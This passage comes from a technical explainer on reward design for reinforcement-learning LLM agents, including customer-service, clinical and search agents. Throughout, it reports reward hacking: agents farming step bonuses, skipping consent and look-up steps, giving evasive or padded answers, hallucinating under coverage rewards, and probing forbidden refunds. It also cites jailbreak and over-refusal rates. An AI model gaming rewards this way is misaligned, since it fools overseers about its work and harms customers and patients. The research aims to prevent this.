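| Phi-3-3.8B | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 / 0.27 | not run | not run | 0.70 / 0.72 |

HIPO improved both compliance and usefulness for every model. Compliance ended close to the required minimum, as the theory predicts. Llama scored 0.85 on compliance when trained for compliance alone; with HIPO it scored 0.70 but was more useful. Phi fell below the minimum on conflicting prompts and made up for it on the others, where it scored 0.74. A shop would care most about the conflicting prompts, so it should set a separate minimum for them.

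Chen and colleagues didn't compare HIPO with a fixed weighted sum of the two scores, so their results show that training on both scores beats training on either alone, but not that a constraint beats a well-chosen weight. The compliance score is averaged over many different instructions, so a model could reach 0.7 while regularly ignoring one of them. The judge that supplied the reward was also the main judge in the test, although the team reports that other frontier models gave consistent verdicts.

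The training carried over to safety instructions. With a safety-oriented system prompt, HIPO reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak benchmark attacks on the smallest model from 30.6% to 22.6%. Over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, whereas fine-tuning on example responses raised it to 28.1%.

### What the guarantees assume

Some variants also limit the probability of releasing a model whose average cost is over the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a test that a model must pass before release. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. They then use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit,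 the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The developer chooses the acceptable probability of releasing a model that is over the limit. With it set to 10%, the team observed no failures in 30 trials.

The guarantee assumes that the learned cost is correct and that prompts won't change after release. This cost model learned only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Its training loss depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding a constant to every cost leaves the loss unchanged, and a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. The method of Du and colleagues needs no separate cost model, but its guarantee also depends on comparisons. They assume that a true cost function determines how often people call one response more harmful than another, and their offline version requires data that cover the relevant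 responses.

A yes-or-no consent flag avoids the arbitrary zero, but it doesn't suit the main version of the release test, which assumes a normally distributed average. Twenty conversations without a violation have a standard deviation of zero, so the upper bound would also be zero. With an exact calculation, the shop would need 149 conversations without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only bounded costs, but the shop would then need about 3,750 conversations.

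An average can also hide rare but severe harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, from its mildest responses to its worst. A developer can give the worst responses more weight. In tests, the method made models less harmful than Safe RLHF did and kept them competitive on helpfulness.

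The optimized constraint is weaker than that ideal. It adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained model beats the reference and ignores the quantiles where it does worse, so a large improvement on ordinary responses could satisfy the constraint while the worst responses get worse. It also relies on the cost model to grade severe harms correctly, although that model may have been trained on few examples of them. For the refund agent, the method would add nothing to a limit on a yes-or-no flag, because the violation rate already determines the flag's whole distribution. It could help if the shop measured the cost of a violation by the size of the unauthorized refund.

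## How should rules score an agent that acts over many steps?

A customer-service agent has to follow rules about its steps as well as its result. Before the refund agent pays anything, the shop may want it to open the order record, tell the customer the amount and get consent, in that order. A reward that checks only the final state of the database can't enforce these protocol rules, because it gives full marks whenever the right amount reaches the right customer, even if the agent didn't get consent first.

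Even strong models skip such steps. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested three models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. On tasks that called for an action such as changing a booking, GPT-5.4 skipped a required look-up before 33.8% of its changes, compared with 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Which rules can a program check?

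Kang and colleagues also divided the airline's written policy into 43 requirements and labelled each by the evidence needed to check it. The counts for each label are below.

| Evidence needed | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments of the tool call | 14 | A reservation has at most five passengers |
| The result of an earlier look-up | 10 | The agent may not change flights on a basic-economy reservation |
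| The dialogue | 15 | The agent lists the details and gets an explicit "yes" before any change |
| The dialogue and a look-up | 4 | The agent cancels for a reason the customer's insurance covers |

The last three rows contain 29 requirements, about two-thirds of the total, which the paper calls process-level. A guard that receives only the pending tool call can't check them, because the agent can make the same booking call whether the customer said "yes" or never answered.

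A reward function has more evidence because it can read the whole log after the rollout. A program could therefore check about 26 of the 43 requirements. These are the 24 in the first two rows and two of the dialogue rules, one that allows a single tool call per turn and one that prescribes a fixed message after a transfer to a human. The other 17 need a person or model to read the conversation. These numbers are approximate because some labels are debatable. For instance, the ban on compensation for unlisted reasons is in the first row, but the amount of a voucher doesn't show why the agent offered it.

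A checker needs the dialogue for those 17 requirements. PolicyGuard is an LLM that reads the conversation before each change and either allows the change or blocks it with advice. The researchers tested a version without a checklist on tasks that required a change. The agent succeeded in 26% of attempts when PolicyGuard could read the dialogue, and failed all 104 when it couldn't. Searching the messages for keywords takes less compute, but it can miss consent because customers phrase it in many ways. The shop's consent button avoids this problem by recording consent in the log, where a rule can check it without reading the dialogue.

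### Writing rules about order

A rule about order needs a notation that can refer to time. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal logic, in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". The rule that every search must be followed at some point by a citation becomes

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

The rules can also contain variables. The shop could require that every refund call have an earlier consent record with the same order number and amount, so consent to a different refund last month wouldn't count. *Sapien* (2026) describes a similar language for blocking tool calls as they happen. It checks sequence and data with code and passes conditions about meaning to an LLM classifier.

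A program can decide some of these rules earlier than others. It can tell that the agent broke the consent rule as soon as the agent calls the refund tool. But if the rule is that a confirmation message must follow every refund, the agent can still comply until the conversation ends.

Elkoussy and Perez gave each rule a weight and scored a rollout's compliance as the share of the total weight it satisfied. This score made up half the reward, the correct answer a quarter, and similarity to a reference sequence of calls a quarter. They used this reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 300 short tasks. On patterns of tool use that the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5.

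That is a large gain, but the setting was favourable. The tools did arithmetic under names like "tool_a", and the model could get the right answer only by following the procedure, so compliance and success went together. The refund agent, however, can please a customer by skipping a step. The score is also a weighted average, so good work on other steps can still make up for missing consent.

### At the end, at each step or at the action

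A developer can apply a rule's reward or penalty at the end of the rollout, at every step, or at the action the rule concerns. In ordinary GRPO, the placement makes no difference because the whole rollout shares one advantage.

The position of a reward matters in algorithms that estimate an advantage for each token, such as PPO, because the reward affects only the tokens up to the point where it arrives. A penalty at the refund call discourages the call and the steps that led to it, but not the agent's later apology.

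How often a penalty or bonus applies matters. Suppose a check runs at every step, deducts 1 whenever it flags a violation, and wrongly flags 2% of compliant steps. A compliant conversation of 20 steps loses 0.4 on average, while one of five steps loses 0.1, so the agent learns to be brief. Bonuses at every step have the opposite effect. *SEARL* (2026), for example, rewards an agent for each plan that a program can parse and each tool call that runs successfully, as well as for solving the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer rollouts or delay the end of the task.

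### Paying a doctor by the question

DoctorAgent-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that questions patients before making a diagnosis, gets a reward for each question. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with GRPO against a patient played by another LLM. The reward is the sum of three terms:

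$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{information}} + R_{\text{compliance}}$$

- The accuracy term is $5\,(F1_{\text{diagnosis}} + F1_{\text{recommendation}})$, where F1 measures how many words the agent's text shares with the reference. Its maximum is 10.
- The information term adds 1 for each question the patient answers normally and deducts 2 for each one the patient refuses to answer.
- The compliance term deducts 2 for each badly formatted question and 5 if the agent makes no diagnosis within the allowed turns.

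Feng and colleagues chose word overlap to prevent reward hacking, but it is a crude measure that gives "chronic gastritis" half marks when the answer is "acute gastritis". The information term is only partly rule-based, because its value depends on how an LLM plays the patient. It also gives a point for any question the patient will answer, even an irrelevant one.

These points can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the agent has ten turns and needs the last one for the diagnosis. If it asks nine answerable questions and scores half marks for accuracy, it earns 9 + 5 = 14. If it asks three good questions and gets everything right, it earns 3 + 10 = 13. Because the terms are added together, the agent can also make up for a format violation by asking two more questions. Doctor-R1, a later consultation agent, has a safety override that prevents a safety failure from being offset in this way.

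There is no clear sign that the agent exploited this. The version without reinforcement learning took more turns and scored 6.5% lower. Training also limited each conversation to a random number of turns between two and ten, which capped the possible gain. Reinforcement learning without the initial fine-tuning on example dialogues scored 5.5% lower, and a fixed turn limit lowered the score by only 1.2%. None of these ablations removed an individual reward term, so they don't show whether the penalties of 2 and 5 helped.

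In a small trial with 20 real patients, the agent's diagnosis matched the reference exactly in 70% of cases.

### Scoring each search query

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's search queries separately. The researchers found that giving a model a search tool can make it more harmful. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the 313 harmful instructions in StrongREJECT without search, 27.3% with search, and 36.3% after training for correct answers alone. Harmful answers were especially common after unsafe queries.

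The team therefore trained on ordinary questions mixed with harmful requests. Ordinary questions earned a reward for the correct answer. On harmful requests, the reward for a correctly formatted rollout was

$$r = 0.5\left[s_{\text{final}} + 0.01\sum_{t \le 3} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\right]$$

Here $s_{\text{final}}$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. The second part covers up to three search queries, where $v(q_t)$ is +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. An LLM judge rated both the answers and the queries. The team trained the main version with PPO and placed each query's reward on the query's last token.

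With these values, searching raises the expected reward if the judge would call the query unsafe less than 22% of the time. But the effect is tiny, because an unsafe first query subtracts only 0.035 inside the brackets, while one extra point of helpfulness adds 1.

The ablations on StrongREJECT gave these results:

| Training of the 7B model | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Rollouts with a search |
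|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% |
| Full SafeSearch | 0.2% | 2.65 | 4.9% |
| No query term | 5.8% | 2.36 | 27.9% |
| No helpfulness score | 1.6% | 1.70 | 19.9% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 1.61 | 1.4% |

Without the query term, harmful answers were more common on all three sets of harmful requests, and safe answers were less helpful on two of them. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small term. The position of the reward may explain it, or the term may break ties between equally good final answers. Zhan and colleagues didn't test the same term at the end of the rollout, so the experiment supports scoring queries but doesn't show that the score should be given at the query.

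The last column also complicates their explanation that the query term teaches the agent to search safely. In the full system, the term cut searches on harmful requests from 27.9% to 4.9%, so much of the safety gain probably came from not searching at all. Without the helpfulness score, it raised searches from 1.4% to 19.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions was as good as after training for correct answers alone, or slightly better, which is consistent with the query term applying only to harmful requests.

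The same LLM judge supplied the training reward and graded the final tests, which may have inflated the results. Still, training worked much better than a filter. Blocking unsafe queries in the agent trained only for correct answers left 31.1% of its answers harmful.

### Bonuses that an agent can farm

An agent can learn to collect an intermediate reward instead of completing the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a football robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball. It vibrates beside the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

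Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards. A step forward earns a bonus, and a step back costs the same amount (apart from discounting). Extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

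In a two-step task, the refund agent opens the order record and then issues the refund, which earns a reward of 1. The shop wants to encourage the first step with a reward of 0.2. It can give a plain bonus each time the agent opens the record, or assign a potential of 0.2 to the state "record open" and 0 to all other states. With γ = 1, an agent that closes and reopens the record earns the following.

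| Action | Plain bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|
| Open the record | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Close it | 0 | −0.2 |
| Open it again | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Issue the refund and finish | +1 | +1 − 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With the plain bonus, each reopening adds 0.2, so the best policy is to keep opening and closing the record for as long as possible. With the potential, the total is 1.0 however often the agent does this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee for tasks of finite length requires every final state to have a potential of zero, so the final −0.2 is essential.

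The guarantee holds even if the potentials are badly chosen, so a learned judge is an attractive way to estimate them. If an LLM estimates the potential of each state, its mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends this construction and points out that the guarantee doesn't cover systems in which an LLM writes an unrestricted step-by-step reward.

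For protocol rules, however, the guarantee is a drawback. An agent that refunds without opening the record earns 1.0, the same as one that follows the procedure. Potential-based rewards can help an agent find a good policy sooner, but they can't make it follow a rule that the main reward ignores. The shop needs a term that changes the best policy, such as a penalty for any refund without an open record, or a one-time bonus. For the same reason, it should put consent and order checks in the main reward.

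Ordinary GRPO does not benefit from potentials. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that, without discounting, potentials change a policy's expected total reward only by a constant that depends on the starting state. All rollouts of a prompt share that state, so subtracting the group mean removes the constant. *PGPO* (2026) avoids this by estimating potentials from groups of rollouts and using their differences to compute a separate advantage for each step.

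### Clinical agents that stopped asking

Rewarding only the final outcome avoids farming, but it can teach an agent to skip the steps that make its decisions reliable. To measure this, Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three simulated tasks: reviewing a prescription refill, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing a dose of a blood thinner. In each, the agent (MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model) can ask about one clinical finding at a time and must then commit to an action. The researchers wrote the simulators, so they could compute the best possible sequence of questions and actions exactly.

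The basic reward is $U - 0.03\,n$, where *U* is the value of the chosen action for the patient's hidden condition and *n* is the number of questions the agent asks. In the chest and abdominal pain task, the optimal policy asks 3.9 questions on average. The untrained model asked 2.5, and after GRPO on this reward it asked 1.8. Its average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but its reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098.

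To counter this, Murphy and Saenz added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measured uncertainty as entropy *H*, which is zero when the condition is certain. The credit for one question is the fall in *H* after the answer, multiplied by a weight λ. Because these reductions add up, the training reward for a whole conversation is

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

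An agent can't farm this credit by repeating a question, because the second answer doesn't reduce uncertainty any further. But the credit is not potential-based shaping in the full sense, because the agent keeps it when the conversation ends, so it rewards certainty even when no further answer could change the decision. Murphy and Saenz say they don't claim that it preserves the best policy.

The dosing task shows how much depends on λ. The optimal policy asks about 2.8 questions there. All the rewards below exclude the credit.

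| Training | Mean questions | Rollouts with one question | Average reward | Reward on cases with high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| λ = 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 in this task, so its credit exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking it once λ is above about 0.09. Below that value, the agent nearly always asked a single question. At λ = 0.2, each useful question added a net 0.036 to the reward in training, and the agent asked too many questions.

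At λ = 0.1 the agent asked roughly the right number of questions, but it earned a lower average reward than the agent that usually asked one. It also did worse on the cases with high clot risk, where Murphy and Saenz attribute the one-question agent's good results to aggressive dosing rather than careful assessment. They explain the lack of improvement in reward by the task itself, since even the optimal policy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075. That explanation is fair, but it also means that usually asking one question was hardly a mistake as measured by the reward. If a clinic wants certain questions asked regardless of the reward, it has to require them with a rule.

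The credit helped more in the chest and abdominal pain task, where the researchers trained three models with it and three without. The average reward rose from 0.285 to 0.313, although the ranges of the two sets of runs overlap. Among the 35 moderate-risk test cases, the share with at least one near-optimal reward in 12 attempts rose from 38% to 67%. The agents still asked an average of only 2.1 questions.

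The evidence for emergencies is much weaker, because only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The untrained model could handle one of them. One of the three models trained without the credit no longer could, while all of those trained with it still could. A further experiment with 14 high-risk cases was less encouraging. The starting model had seen few emergencies in its example dialogues, but it could reach a near-optimal result in all 14 cases within 12 attempts. After training with the credit, it could do so in 14% of them, although the average reward across the 14 cases rose from −0.285 to 0.092.

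In the refill task, the credit didn't stop the decline. A model already trained on careful example dialogues asked 2.8 questions on average. After GRPO, it asked 1.3 without the credit and 1.6 with it. Its reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 without the credit and 0.043 with it. Overall reward rose in both versions, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen an improvement.

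### Obeying the prohibitions without finishing the job

Protocol rules either forbid or require something, and an agent can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured the difference between the two kinds of rule. This Salesforce benchmark contains 555 customer-service and business tasks in which agents change simulated company records. Programs check the agent's actions, their arguments and order, and the final records, while an LLM judge checks only the replies. An agent passes a task only if it passes all of the task's checks.

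In 165 of these tasks, the agent is forbidden some action, such as calling a particular tool, using another customer's data, or changing a particular record. Sixteen systems attempted each of the 165 tasks once, for a total of 2,640 trials.

| Result on tasks with prohibitions | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed every prohibition | 2,408 | 91.2% |
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Obeyed the prohibitions but failed something else | 644 | 24.4% |

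In nearly three-quarters of the failures on these tasks, the agent did nothing forbidden. On the benchmark as a whole, the most common failure for every system was a missing or incorrect action. A team that checked only for forbidden actions would therefore overrate its agent. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that an absence of violations doesn't prove restraint, because the model may have done too little or the system may not have offered it the forbidden tool at that point.

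The opposite mistake is to trust the agent's reply. For the four systems analysed this way, checking only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one trial, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. The reply, the actions and their order all passed, and only the doubled loyalty points in the final record revealed the error.

As a training reward, the benchmark's all-or-nothing score would have the same weakness as a hard gate when every rollout in a group fails. The refund shop could instead reward each required step once and keep the hard gate for forbidden actions. Like the benchmark, it should also count a forbidden call as a violation even if the tool rejects it. Otherwise the agent could try unauthorized refunds without penalty and keep the ones that go through.

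## What happened when a deployed support agent's reward was revised step by step?

Companies rarely publish what happened to an agent each time they changed its reward. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) does so for an agent that T-Tech built to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral programme. The researchers trained it with a dozen versions of the reward and tried two of the resulting agents on live customers.

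A typical customer asks why the bonus for inviting a friend hasn't arrived. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, can look up the customer's applications and offers, and search a knowledge base of 12 files. It then answers, asks a question, hands the conversation to a human operator, or returns the customer to general routing. All seven of its tools are read-only, so it can't pay a bonus or change a record.

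### Learning from operators who know more

Human operators can open records that the agent can't. Their past replies are the obvious examples for the agent to learn from, but they can include facts from those records. An LLM checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 operator replies against the knowledge base and tool records, and found full support for 74.8% of the claims. An agent that imitates the rest learns to state things it has no way of knowing. The checker tended to flag too many claims. On 100 test examples, it found 90% of the unsupported claims, but a third of the claims it flagged were supported.

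The team first had a model rewrite the replies to remove unsupported claims, then trained the agent to imitate the rewritten replies. This agent met the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations. An agent trained to imitate a GPT-5.5 agent's replies, with hallucinated answers filtered out, did so in 80.4% and became the baseline.

For reinforcement learning, the team used the operator replies only as a list of facts worth mentioning. The reward is built on two scores:

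- Precision, *p*, measures how well the claims in the answer are supported by evidence the agent retrieved in that rollout.
- Coverage, *c*, measures how fully the answer includes the operator's claims, normally only the verified ones.

GPT-5.5 assigns both scores by comparing eight rollouts of the same conversation. The method comes from OpenPipe's *RULER*, which assumes that an LLM can rank several attempts more easily than it can score one alone, and that GRPO needs only relative scores. The second assumption applies less here because T-Tech multiplies the scores and caps the total, so it matters whether the judge is generous or strict with a particular group.

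To discourage the agent from avoiding difficult questions, a separate rule gives no reward for a handoff unless the customer's last message contains words that suggest they want a human, or the case appears to need no look-up. The refund agent's immediate refusal (D) would probably earn nothing under a rule like this.

### How reliable are the offline scores?

The team tested each version on 500 other conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to handle. The agent wrote one response to the customer's last message, and GPT-5.5 judged it. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that make an unsupported claim, distort the evidence or break a response rule. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that address what the customer needs. The text-answer rate shows whether an agent keeps its hallucination rate low by giving fewer text answers.

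The hallucination judge agreed only moderately with people. On 1,025 held-out answers, human reviewers had found an error in 83% of the answers it flagged, and it flagged 74% of the answers in which they had found one. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38. The team then examined all 291 disagreements. In 70 of them, the annotation tool had garbled a currency symbol, in 40 the reviewers had overlooked a missing piece of required information, and in 103 the judge had missed a real error. Correcting the labels in the first two groups raised κ to 0.62, but correcting labels only where the judge and the reviewers disagree can't lower their agreement.

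The intent judge reached a κ of 0.60 on 270 held-out responses, and 35% of the errors it flagged weren't errors according to the human majority. The team reports no repeated training runs for the reward versions, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

| Reward | Hallucinations | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
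| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1, retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1, retrieval bonus, rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Precision-dominant core, bonus, rulebook gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Precision-dominant core, bonus, specific checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same with length and format penalties (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

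### Coverage against precision

Training on coverage alone made the model hallucinate more often than it had before training, because the reward rose with each operator claim in the answer and had no penalty for invented information. When the reward also counted unverified operator claims, the hallucination rate rose to 82.4%. Intent match stayed high throughout, probably because an invented payment date still addresses a question about when the bonus will arrive. A high intent match is reassuring only if the hallucination rate is low.

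Rewarding precision alone had the opposite effect. Hallucinations fell to 24.8% because short or evasive answers contain few claims that could be wrong, but intent match fell to 61.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had seen the same problem at Meta, where a model rewarded only for factual precision wrote shorter, less detailed answers. When they rewarded detail as well, a model could still score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added a third term that rewards answers an LLM prefers to a reference model's, and reported 23.1 percentage points fewer hallucinations and 23% more correct facts.

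That result is not yet well established. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this reward for a tenth of the original steps. Precision rose slightly, but the number of correct facts fell. In a separate comparison, 36% of the biographies from their version contained supported but irrelevant claims. T-Tech's coverage score is less exposed to this problem because it counts only facts that an operator chose to tell that customer.

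To balance the two scores, T-Tech took their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2pc/(p+c)$, which is low if either score is low. The result fell between the two extremes, with a hallucination rate of 32.5% and an intent match of 68.3%.

### Paying the agent to look things up

Agents trained on F1 nearly stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns. The team added a bonus of 0.2*pk*, where *k* is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved, and capped the total at 1. Multiplying by *p* means an agent can't get the full bonus by opening the right page and then ignoring it. Hallucinations fell to 26.7%, but the agent answered fewer customers and met their needs less often.

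Doubling the bonus to 0.4 raised hallucinations to 30.7%, probably because the reward is capped at 1. Suppose the agent retrieves every relevant section and writes an answer with a precision of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.69. With the smaller bonus, the reward is 0.85, so a more accurate answer would still increase it. With the larger bonus, the reward is already 1, so training no longer rewards removing the remaining unsupported claims. The team offers this as a possible explanation and didn't test it by removing the cap.

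Finding evidence is no longer the final agent's main difficulty. When the team replaced the agent's search results with exactly the right passages in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, the hallucination rate fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

### From one broad rulebook to ten checks

An answer can be well supported and still break a rule. For instance, a tool may show the inviter's bonus when the customer is the invited friend, who isn't supposed to see it. The team therefore multiplied the reward by

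$$0.4 + 0.6\,g$$

where *g* is a score from 0 to 1 for following the rulebook. GPT-5.5 gives this score after reading the rules and comparing the answers, so this is an LLM-graded rule, and the floor of 0.4 makes it a soft gate. Hallucinations fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. Part of that drop is to be expected, since the hallucination rate includes broken response rules.

The team next replaced F1, the core of the reward, with $p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$, where $p$ is precision and $c$ is coverage, because F1 barely increases with precision when coverage is low. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 increases F1 by only 0.05 but increases the new score by 0.22. With the bonus and the gate unchanged, hallucinations fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, while intent match and the text-answer rate changed by less than two points.

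The team then replaced the broad gate with specific checks based on human review. Support-quality assessors read 674 of the agent's answers and wrote comments. The team grouped the comments by type of error, dropped matters of taste such as greetings, and turned the rest into 14 yes-or-no checks, some run in code and others by an LLM. The errors included confusing the inviter with the invited friend, not saying when a bonus would be paid, and ignoring a customer's frustration.

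A check was kept only if it flagged more than 5% of the agent's responses and a clearly higher share of them than of the operators' replies to the same conversations. Ten checks met both conditions. The comparison with operators is sensible, because a check that experienced staff fail just as often may be measuring something harmless. But it would also discard a check for a rule that both the staff and the agent neglect, and the 5% threshold would discard checks for rare but serious violations, so a shop shouldn't put its consent rule through this filter.

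Each check got a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, with the highest for mandatory rules and restricted disclosures. The weights of the checks an answer fails add up to a severity *s*, limited to 1, and the main part of the reward becomes

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pk\bigr)\,(1 - 0.6s)$$

Compared with the rulebook gate, this version raised intent match from 60.5% to 70.5% and text answers from 78.2% to 89.3%, and it reduced hallucinations from 12.3% to 8.1%. It is the only step in the sequence that clearly improved all three.

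The ten checks should not get all the credit for these gains, because the team also added a separate score for missing the customer's intent in the same step. That score increases *s* and normally limits how much coverage can count. It may explain most of the gain in intent match, since an earlier experiment that added an intent score to the F1 reward, with the broad gate still in place, had raised intent match from 59.1% to 72.4%. The checks are more likely to explain the lower hallucination rate, but no run tested them separately.

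GPT-5.5 was also the judge in training, which may have inflated these scores. Three other models re-scored the imitation baseline and the final agent, and all found fewer hallucinations in the final agent. Kimi K3, for example, flagged 4.5% of the baseline's answers and 1.5% of the final agent's. Nobody re-scored the intermediate versions. The team had also used the same 500 conversations to choose among rewards. On 500 later conversations, though, the final agent did slightly better, with hallucinations in 7.1% of its answers against 11.2% for the baseline.

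The last revision penalized malformed endings and rollouts of more than 5,000 tokens. It changed each offline score by at most one point, and the team kept it to control costs.

### The style reward that lost with customers

The team tested an intent score as part of an attempt to reward helpfulness by having the agent write like an operator. They sorted past conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote a template for each, specifying the expected order of points, level of detail and tone. They then replaced coverage in the F1 reward with a blend of 70% template score and 30% intent score.

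When GPT-5.5 judged how well answers fitted the template, it preferred the style agent's to the final agent's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-5.5 had agreed reasonably well with people on 1,500 pairs (κ = 0.63). But the final agent did better in a nine-day randomized trial with about 3,800 customers per group. It closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 78.6% for the style agent, and reduced operators' time per customer by 28.6%, compared with 11.0%.

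So resembling an operator was a poor proxy for being useful. But the trial doesn't show that the style term itself caused the harm, because the final agent also had the newer core and the ten checks. Some offline scores were consistent with the trial. The style agent hallucinated in 23.5% of its answers, almost three times the final agent's rate, and gave fewer text answers. Intent match was the misleading offline score. The imitation baseline led the final agent on it by nine points, yet closed 82.2% of conversations.

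Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why a judge's agreement with people can't settle this. A company needs to know whether changes in the offline score predict changes in the online result, and it can learn that only from many past changes measured both ways. A judge can also be less accurate for one version than for another. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge that recognizes 3 percentage points fewer of the new version's good answers makes a real 2-point improvement look like a 0.25-point loss. Training against a judge can easily make its accuracy differ between versions, usually with errors that favour the new one.

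Offline scores can still be useful. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of a card-delivery agent at the bank Nubank and found that versions with fewer offline failures had more satisfied customers. The judges looked for concrete failures, such as not checking the delivery data, which is closer to T-Tech's ten checks than to its style templates. The team also revised prompts and tools instead of training the model against the judges, so the agent had less opportunity to exploit them. The correlation comes from only 11 versions, and the team used the offline scores to screen out unpromising versions before launch.

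### The live test

T-Tech then tested the final agent against the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side.

| Measure | Old bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 s | 93 s |
| Customers back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed interactions with a consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
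| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

A conversation also counts as closed when the customer gives up, but the drop in repeat contacts makes that a less likely explanation for the gain. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, assessors found critical errors in 0.7%, below the company's limit of 5%.

This test provides little evidence about the reward, because the new system differed from the old scripted bot in its model, tools and knowledge base as well as its training. The nine-day trial is more informative, because the imitation baseline started from the same model as the final agent and used the same tools. Assessors who didn't know which agent they were reading found critical errors in 3.1% of the baseline's conversations and 0.9% of the final agent's. They found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of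 the baseline's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. This is the best evidence that the claim-level reward worked, since it doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's judgement. However, the trial compared two whole training methods, so it can't show which revision of the reward mattered.

### Would the same revisions work elsewhere?

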